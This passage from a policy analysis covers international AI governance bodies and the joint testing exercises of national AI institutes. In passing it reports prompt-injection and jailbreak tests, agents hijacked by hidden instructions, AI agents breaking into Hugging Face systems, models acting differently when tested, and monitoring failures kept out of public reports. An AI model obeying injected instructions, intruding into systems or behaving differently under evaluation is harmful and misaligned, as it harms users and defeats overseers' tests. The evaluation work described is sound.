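Their model for the UN report was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each report line by line, so ministers can't easily dismiss findings their own officials accepted. But the process typically takes five to seven years. A five-year report begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would still be unfinished. Line-by-line approval also lets governments soften the findings, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

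Bringing in more countries also widens the subject, because many governments worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its most extreme risks. Even in the small group of mostly rich countries that advised on the first international report, the Irish representative complained that the tone was "excessively negative". Wider membership would also make it harder to agree on evidence, because much of the newest comes from companies or from papers that no journal has reviewed. A few independent scientists can judge such evidence case by case, but 195 governments would struggle to do so.

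Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to use the independent report without relying on it alone, since countries that had no part in writing it might otherwise reject both reports. Neither report would be delayed for the other. As possible hosts for the independent one, they considered the Network, the OECD and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations. They rated the Network strong at withstanding political disputes but weak on global inclusion. The OECD had the best record of producing expert reports every year, but its narrow membership was a drawback. If only one report were possible, they thought the UN should probably lead it.

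### What the UN set up

Something close to the independent report already existed. The UK government had commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit, with Yoshua Bengio as its chair and the British institute as its secretariat. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN named advisers who could comment on drafts. The latest full edition, published in February 2026, covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, and it makes no policy recommendations.

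The UN's own body looks very different from the one Pouget and colleagues had in mind. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN Panel") without a vote. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They review existing research and publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. They may not deal with military AI.

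Governments can give the UN Panel their views, but they don't approve its text. The Panel can therefore work much faster than the IPCC, but no government has committed itself to the findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this design because they feared a scientist-led UN report would dilute the material on AI risks and still not gain governments' support. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, raised a related concern in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke argued that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

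The UN Panel has worked quickly. It first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) covered most of the subjects that supporters of a wider agenda care about. On jobs, the panel cited a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, alongside Danish data showing almost no effect, and concluded that research did not yet allow a clear conclusion. On language, it gave the example of machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

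In September the UN Panel took up a subject that the institutes work on. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers to share. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the incident. The experts found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable ones, though they did not predict a severe loss of control.

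In November, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* returned to the wider agenda. It found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that they can use test questions written with native speakers to check how well a system works in their own languages. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

Governments have their own meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in the same resolution. Its agenda includes human rights, accountability, human oversight and help for developing countries. The first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Aneja and Gupta (2026) described the Dialogue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* as a rare opportunity when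 other routes to cooperation were shrinking.

The session produced a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the 2027 session have a harder job because they must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities. Both UN bodies also have insecure finances. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary donations. The Assembly may use a review in its session beginning in September 2027 to decide whether they continue.

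### The OECD, the G20 and the two largest AI powers

The OECD, whose 38 members generally decide by consensus, has published AI principles, tracks how countries apply them, and runs a database of AI incidents. In 2024 it was piloting a way for companies to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct. This work makes the OECD a good place to collect comparable information, including on social effects, but it can't require companies to provide it.

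The G20 has no comparable technical operation, but its members include the United States, China and India. Britain will chair it in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and had already offered Britain as an "honest broker" in September, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

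- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's government has told the British institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute would supply the technical proposals and governments would negotiate over them, which is close to the division of labour that supporters of other forums want. The compact is so far only a British proposal.

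At the G20 summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI and said that humans must always remain responsible for decisions, the Deccan Herald reported. President Trump boycotted that summit, and the US government had rejected centralised international control of AI. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 produced under its American presidency, opened with productivity, industry and economic growth.

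The United States and China have also begun to talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This resembles the emergency plan Fort had thought the two countries might manage. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

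### Who does which task

The table compares what these bodies may do with what the two agendas require.

| Task | Who does it now | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test unreleased frontier models | National institutes; the EU's AI Office can require access | The UN Panel only reviews existing research |
| Develop common test methods and standards | The Network; the ISO/IEC committee; soon the British institute, for the G20 | Duplicated |
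| Summarise research on frontier risks | International AI Safety Report; UN Panel | Duplicated |
| Summarise research on jobs, rights, health and languages | UN Panel; OECD | Some overlap |
| Do new research on those effects | Universities, think tanks and some institutes | No international body here has to do it |
| Collect incident reports | OECD; EU AI Office; US–China channel | Several partial systems, no worldwide duty to report |
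| Discuss AI policy with nearly every country | Global Dialogue | Two days a year at most |
| Discuss military AI | US–China talks | Outside the remit of the UN Panel and the Dialogue |
| Set common limits on acceptable risk | Nobody | The Manchester Compact could try |
| Check that companies keep their promises | The EU's AI Office, for duties under EU law | Nobody does it worldwide |
| Pay for skills and computing power in poorer countries | Scattered programmes | The UN Secretary-General has proposed a global fund |

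This position is weakest on new research. An institute that declines to study AI in hospitals or benefits offices can't leave the subject to the UN Panel, because the Panel can only summarise what others have found. According to its July report, the evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. If nobody checks the Marathi-language advice that an AI service gives farmers, the Panel will have no findings on it to summarise.

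One remedy would be for national governments to gather the data and the UN to combine it. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) says this would be cheaper for the UN and notes that the World Health Organization already monitors epidemic risks this way. An institute could contribute its own results in a common format at little extra cost. But most countries have no institute, and the UN Panel found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Data would therefore be hardest to get from the countries where evidence is scarcest.

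### Does the overlap matter?

Critics of this arrangement can point out that the forums already compete for the same subjects and experts. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. The UN Panel's July report cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on AI before they have good evidence or wait and perhaps act too late. Agreement between the two reports therefore doesn't amount to two independent confirmations.

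The duplication still has some value, because the reports can persuade different people. A government that distrusts a report commissioned by Britain may take the same finding more seriously from a group that includes scientists from China, Russia and Uganda. Two short summaries of frontier risk cost little compared with two testing programmes. Duplicated standards would do more harm, since a developer could face one test method from the Network and another from the G20. The British institute belongs to the Network and is drafting the G20 proposals, so it is well placed to prevent such a conflict.

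The UN Panel sees the present arrangement as inadequate. Its report lists the AI summits, the standards organisations, the OECD and the Network among the existing venues, and calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It suggests a permanent UN platform as one promising option, alongside the others. That would help countries that belong to none of the smaller groups, but it would also add another forum.

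### Great powers can choose their forum

A harder problem is that powerful countries can ignore a forum they dislike. The Philippine outlet Inquirer reported that a US official said Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The official also complained that the UN's selection of the experts lacked transparency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres replied that the experts were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies. The United States also stayed out of November's Paris Declaration, while pursuing direct talks with China and a G20 text about growth.

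Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, contrasted the UN Panel, which all 193 UN members established, with a G7 meeting where heads of state sat with technology executives. But a forum that includes nearly every country can still have little influence over the companies that build frontier models. According to the UN Panel's report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has another 15%.

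The UN can probably remain a place to publish evidence about AI's wider effects, because the UN Panel doesn't need Washington's approval to publish, and two American scientists sit on it despite their government's objections. But common limits on risk would mean little without the United States and China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gave little reason to expect the two countries to agree on any, though their governments have since started talking.

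### Getting evidence to people who decide

Even a good report may change nothing. The UN Panel cannot prescribe policy, the Dialogue has so far produced only a summary, and no minister has to respond to either. The IPCC model would have dealt with part of this problem by requiring officials to go through the findings themselves, but the UN gave that up so the work could move faster.

The British institute raised its concerns much more directly, by writing to Burnham about the growing risks. He had the letter published on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. The same day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the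 subject at the top of the G20's agenda.

An institute could also brief its own ministers on evidence it didn't produce. If the UN Panel reported that safeguards fail more often in some languages, a national institute could explain which local services were affected. That would take a few days of staff time, far less than running the study. It would also mean that someone inside each government with an institute reads the UN's work.

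But Burnham's response also shows how international talks can delay action at home. The government is going ahead with a cyber security bill that requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the Budget added £500 million for work that includes frontier AI testing and cyber defence. The dedicated AI law, however, has to wait for an international agreement. The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant member could delay that agreement for a long time.

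## Whether shared tests give results governments can rely on

Burnham wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and the British institute is preparing technical proposals for the G20. Other governments can use a British finding only if their own testers would get much the same result from the same model. The case for a narrow technical agenda also depends on this, because a body that concentrates on testing gives ministers numbers they can't use if scores depend more on the tester than on the model.

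The Network has published three joint testing exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later one. The organisers wanted to compare methods and didn't try to establish whether any model was safe to release.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | What the members tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | 14 in the multilingual test |
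| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards against harmful requests; hacking (Mistral Large only) | 10 in the safeguards test |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Four unnamed models, two for each topic | AI agents: fraud and data leaks; hacking | 9 in the fraud and leak tests |

The named models are much less capable than today's, so their scores matter little now. The differences between testers' scores are more useful, because they came from choices that testers still have to make.

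### One model, three scores

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes put the same questions to the same model. One set was GSM8K, a public benchmark consisting of a fixed set of school maths problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the teams traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text they let the model write while reasoning. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives Singapore's corrected score as 96.2%.

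A reading test called SQuAD2.0 produced a gap that no amount of debugging could close. It includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The scores combine how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer it gave:

- Britain gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3.
- Singapore gave basic instructions and four worked examples, and got 77.5.
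- The United States gave no examples, but told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. It got 82.7.

Nobody had made a mistake. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, so an official worried about everyday errors should use that one. The American score is probably closer to what a skilled user could get, so it is the one to use if the worry is a determined attacker. An official who sees only "the score on SQuAD2.0" may rely on the wrong one.

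The United States ran the multilingual test alone. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers gave the model examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question, so part of the gap may have come from the test.

### When the grader and the speaker disagree

The second exercise focused on languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them all, and a language model graded the answers. Staff at the institutes then graded the answers that were in languages they knew and compared their grades with the automated ones.

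*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

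The automated grader disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, the figure was 5% or less. In the most common type of disagreement, the model opened with a warning and then helped anyway, and the grader accepted the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a professional. The automated grader rated this as factual and suitably cautious, while the human marker thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

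Human marks were imperfect too. Most languages had few reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's team had prompts translated into Hong Kong Cantonese, but judged the answers by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A prompt about copyright in T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" no longer worked as a test, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. Reproducing the poem could still be illegal in another country.

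Still, the exercise found real differences between languages. When a model's English answer got a different mark from its answer in another language, the content of the two answers differed in over 80% of cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also cited the exercise's findings on the gaps between automated and human grading in its guidance on multilingual safeguards.

A smaller team tested Mistral Large's hacking ability in the same exercise, using a benchmark called Cybench and a French one that required 130,000 runs. This time the members agreed on prompts and software before they started. That saved them time when they compared results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

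### Agents are harder to grade

By July 2025 the members had moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, which the agents carried out with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which included a password, or reading a file in which someone had hidden an instruction to send money to a stranger.

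The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent failed if it carried out a harmful request, refused a harmless one or, on some tasks, couldn't operate the tools. In English, the agents broke down on about 30% of the harmless tasks. A clumsy agent and a dangerous one could therefore get the same score, and a bank regulator would need to know which it was dealing with. Seah and colleagues suggested reporting a separate pass rate for each type of task.

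The numbers were also imprecise. By a standard calculation, a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, not counting any disagreement over grading.

Of the two language models that graded the agents' work, one disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The agents failed roughly two-thirds of the tasks overall, so a grader that marked every task as a failure would have disagreed with the humans only about a third of the time. In the worst languages, the automated graders seem to have done little better than such a grader would. Newer models may well be better graders, but a tester would have to check this in each language before relying on them.

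Some disagreements came from plain errors. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the automated graders classed the request as harmless. Other disagreements were matters of opinion. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, humans marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some automated graders marked it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished the task. Members also debated whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

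South Korea and Singapore followed up with their own test, outside the Network's series. They examined whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary tasks with no attacker (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). In the accompanying paper (2026), the Institute warned that human and automated graders may disagree because they view a task and its context differently.

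Eight of the ten members have run models in at least one exercise. Adan and colleagues coded every institute's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran its tests. Australia ran tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The records don't show whether Kenya could have run them itself or wanted to. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in a scoring system they didn't control.

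### Which settings mattered in the hacking tests

The hacking strand of the third exercise was more reassuring. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the role of the AI Office, the Network's only enforcer, which has thus already compared methods with two advisory bodies.

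Most of the changes made little difference. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect in the main statistical analysis. Doubling the amount of text the agent could process barely helped. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, made one model perform worse but not the other.

The choice of benchmark mattered far more. With the same settings, one of the models solved about 67% of the 79 hacking puzzles in Intercode but about 10% of the 40 harder ones in Cybench. A headline could accurately report either figure as the model's success rate on hacking tasks.

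How testers counted repeated attempts also mattered. On 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, the second model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so the share of puzzles it solved at least once was 57 percentage points higher than the share it solved every time.

The tests also contained faults. The instructions for one puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was really called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. An automated search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's. The agents could sometimes work around these problems, so the faults didn't cause all those failures. But such faults tend to make a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous mistake for a government worried about hacking.

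### How the choices add up

A simplified example shows how these choices can interact. Suppose a tester sends a model dangerous requests and counts each response as a pass if it gives no harmful help. The model gives harmful help 5% of the time in English and 10% of the time in Swahili. Human graders catch every harmful answer, but an automated grader misses the half that open with a warning.

The tester also has to choose how many times to try each request. With one attempt, the model's pass rate in English is 95%. With ten, it passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table:

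| Language and grader | Pass rate with one attempt | Pass rate with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| English, human | 95% | 60% |
| English, automated | 97.5% | 78% |
| Swahili, human | 90% | 35% |
| Swahili, automated | 95% | 60% |

A government that required a pass rate of at least 90% would accept the same model on every one-attempt result and reject it on every ten-attempt result. One attempt reasonably tests what happens when a curious teenager asks once, but ten attempts are closer to what a criminal would do.

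Mixing graders causes a less obvious mistake. An official who compared human-graded English answers with machine-graded Swahili ones would see 95% for both and miss that the model gives harmful help twice as often in Swahili as in English.

Real models refuse some requests every time and repeatedly comply with others, so extra attempts would usually lower the pass rate by less than this. But the official still needs to know the language, the grader and the number of attempts to interpret a pass rate.

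### What the members have agreed

The eight points the Network published in February 2026 deal with much of this. Members agreed that evaluators should decide whether they are measuring a model at its best or in ordinary use, and choose their settings accordingly. That choice would have explained the three reading scores in the pilot. Evaluators should also check for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, report each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

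NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called this consensus "preliminary", and it came with five open questions. One was whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real-world harm. AISI reported that another was how far evaluators should follow the same report template.

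The best-practice document of July 2026 turned the general points into instructions. One of the most useful concerns tuning prompts, or adjusting them until a model does well. If testers tune prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the score may overstate how well the model does on new questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups. With 1,000 questions, a tester might explore with 5, tune the prompts on 745 and keep 250 unseen for the final test.

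Other instructions would have prevented some of the problems in the joint exercises:

- **Start small.** A short trial run, checked against published scores, might have exposed Singapore's low maths result before the full test.
- **Check the grader.** Evaluators should compare automated marks with human ones on a representative sample.
- **Repeat the test.** Several runs show how much a score varies by chance. Answers can differ even when the temperature is zero.
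- **Record the set-up.** This includes the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, and which company hosted it, since the same model can perform differently on different hosts.

Some of this advice matches what a regulator can already ask for. Under the EU's code of practice, developers' evaluations must be reproducible, and developers must show that the results are sound and apply outside the test.

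The document's scope is narrow, however. It doesn't cover red-teaming, the interpretation of results, the special problems of agents, or how to build a new test. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to do something rather than whether it can, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than with, say, an internet search. The members have therefore agreed least about the tests that are most important for assessing the gravest risks. A government that wants to know whether a model will try to escape human control needs a propensity evaluation, and one that wants to know whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen needs an uplift study.

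They intend to fill part of the gap. AISI reported in July that the next guidance would pay particular attention to agents. Singapore's institute has already suggested using a mix of fixed rules, automated graders and people to judge both what a system achieves and how it does so.

### Access without usable evidence

Even good guidance can't help evaluators who have too little access or can't report their findings. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that such access produces useful results.

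In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations proposed that evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators should also disclose their methods and how much access they had. Companies should invite several organisations and let them report where they disagree. An institute that tests a model under a confidentiality agreement could easily fall short on disclosure, even if it is otherwise independent of the company.

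Disclosure matters because the same verdict can rest on different reasons. Suppose a company reports that its current model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and outside evaluators agree. They may agree because the safeguards work, or only because the model isn't yet capable enough to do much harm. The company may also have shown them examples of monitoring failures that it left out of the public version of its report.

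A government that read only the public version would trust the monitoring too much. It might also attribute the low risk to the safeguards, even if the real reason was the model's limited ability, which would change as models improved.

Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a good score may not predict how they behave in ordinary use.

### More measurement or a different kind of evidence?

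Supporters of a technical agenda can fairly reply that the institutes found most of these problems by testing together and have started to fix them. In the pilot, the gap between the highest and lowest maths scores shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6 once the teams compared code. In the third exercise, the institutes used two automated graders instead of one and kept the automated marks on a separate sheet so they wouldn't influence the human markers. If the institutes stopped this work, governments would still receive test results from companies but would be less able to spot the faults in them.

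The reply is convincing about wrong file names, badly checked graders and unreported settings, but less so about disagreements over what counts as harm. More test runs won't settle whether an agent may send a named patient's data to a doctor, so somebody has to make a rule. More precise scores for a model also won't reveal much about harms that depend on the hospital or benefits office using it.

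A government also needs more precision when a result is close to the point where its decision would change. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British institute's simulated network in every run, so a slightly different set-up would probably have led to the same warning. Ministers can reasonably act on a result like that now. They shouldn't yet choose between two models because one scored three points higher, or assume that a safeguard tested in English works equally well in Telugu.

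A blind repeat would help to decide whether institutes should put more effort into measurement or move some of it elsewhere. Several institutes would test the same current model for the same stated purpose, without seeing each other's results until they had finished. They should then compare the decisions that their results would support. If the limit were 50%, scores of 30%, 36% and 41% would all support the same decision, although they differ by up to 11 points. Scores of 47%, 51% and 54% are closer together but would lead to different decisions. If agreement improved from one round to the next, that would be a strong argument for continuing. If it stalled even with shared software and instructions, more of the same work would be hard to justify.

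The pilot came closest to this, since the three institutes ran their tests separately before comparing results. But they used old benchmarks, two of which were probably so easy that strong models would score about the same, and no decision depended on the outcome.

The other evidence would come from comparing test scores with what happens after release. Institutes could take 20 agents that businesses already use, rank them by how often they leak data in tests, and see whether those that leak most in tests also leak most in practice. If they do, governments can rely on the test even if people disagree about some borderline answers. If different institutes get the same ranking but it doesn't match what happens in practice, they are measuring the wrong thing, and would do better to study how people use the agents and build new tests from what they find.

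None of the three exercises included such a comparison. It would require reliable records of leaks and other incidents, which most institutes have no power to demand. So even a body that only wanted to improve its tests would need someone to collect incident reports.

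## Whether a technical mandate keeps a body out of politics

Better methods are of little use if a government can stop its testers from running tests or publishing results. LaRivee expected a purely technical remit to spare the institutes such interference. Events since early 2025 have tested that expectation, because the British institute, the American one and the Network all began as technical bodies with no power to regulate.

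### Four changes of name

At the start of 2025 all three had "safety" in their names. By the end of the year none did.

| When | Old name | New name | Reason officials gave | Change in the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | Focus on risks with security implications | Bias left the stated priorities; tests for hacking and weapons risks continued |
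| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Fewer limits on innovators | More attention to national security and foreign models |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | NAAIMES | Long-term priorities and the pace of AI development | Closer focus on measurement; Britain became coordinator |
| Autumn 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CAISSI | "Artificial" undersells the technology | Almost none |

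Britain's technology secretary could rename the institute and narrow its priorities because it belonged to the technology ministry. The American change went further. In the US Department of Commerce's announcement, Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that earlier standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation and make sure that commercial systems met national security standards. Those two jobs can conflict, since a bad test result may hold back a product that the centre is supposed to enhance.

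By March 2026 the centre's priorities were largely about competition. A NIST presentation (2026) listed five: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad to favour American AI, tracking the contest with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Supporting secure deployment comes closest to what the institute did under its original name.

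The Network's members changed its name at a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology and that public trust would help countries adopt AI and create jobs. The announcement didn't mention inclusion, one of the Network's four areas of work a year earlier, or say whether the new name was meant to keep the United States involved. That motive seems plausible, because the US government had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months before, and all ten members stayed.

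The latest American renaming followed President Trump's order that the whole federal government replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and had little to do with the centre itself. Trump argued that "artificial" was the wrong word for what he called "extreme intelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described the label as part of an effort to shift the narrative about AI. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The new name is awkward for a measurement body because it implies a level of ability that the centre's measurements haven't established.

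The centre also has duties that no laboratory could carry out. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A defender of LaRivee could fairly object that the centre no longer has a purely technical mandate, so its troubles don't count against such mandates. But it did have one until June 2025, and that didn't stop the commerce secretary from changing it.

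### Chinese models under American tests

The centre's evaluations of Chinese models show how sound measurement can serve a national policy. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to study frontier models from China and publish the results. The first major report came that September and compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it found that:

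- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- Agents based on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
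- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

A company choosing a model for its customer service agent would want to know about the hijacking result, no matter who paid for the test. Some of the other findings depend more on how the centre framed the question. The report's headline claim on price was that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but the evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's flagship. The test of political narratives checked whether models repeated Beijing's, so a model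 that repeated misleading claims from Washington could still have done well.

Eric Hartford, who develops open AI models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he pointed out that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, data theft or backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave). That is a good reply to anyone who reads the report as proof of sabotage, but it doesn't refute the jailbreaking and hijacking results, because a model built without malicious intent can still have weak safeguards.

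Others have used the centre's findings to argue for new restrictions. An article on Just Security, a site about law and national security, called for limits on Chinese AI partly because the models repeat Communist Party talking points even when Americans run them on their own computers. It conceded that running the models this way sends no data to China.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some of the same models, but to measure the gap in hacking ability for open-weight models. It chose GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and an American open model could just as easily have been included. A British minister who reads the result will think about what happens when anyone can download such a model, while an American official who reads the centre's version will think about China.

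The centre's later reports are more balanced. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level overall with an American model from six months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models. The inclusion of this favourable finding suggests that the centre wasn't only trying to embarrass Chinese developers.

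But outsiders can't check everything. The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on its own private benchmark, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. NIST promised a fuller description later. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them, but it prevents a sceptical Chinese or European tester from repeating the evaluation.

### The centre loses directors and some of its voice

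In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. The next director, Chris Fall, held the post until July.

In May the Commerce Department deleted without explanation a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer. The agreements may have survived, since CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) still described them in June as a basis for testing models before and after release.

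On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, the pause was to last while agencies carried out the president's June order on testing. In early August the White House declared that work finished, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

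That description goes too far. The list of the centre's work kept by NIST includes several items from after the June order:

- assessments of Chinese models
- guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents while developers train and evaluate models
- a draft guide to uplift studies, open for public comment until February 2027
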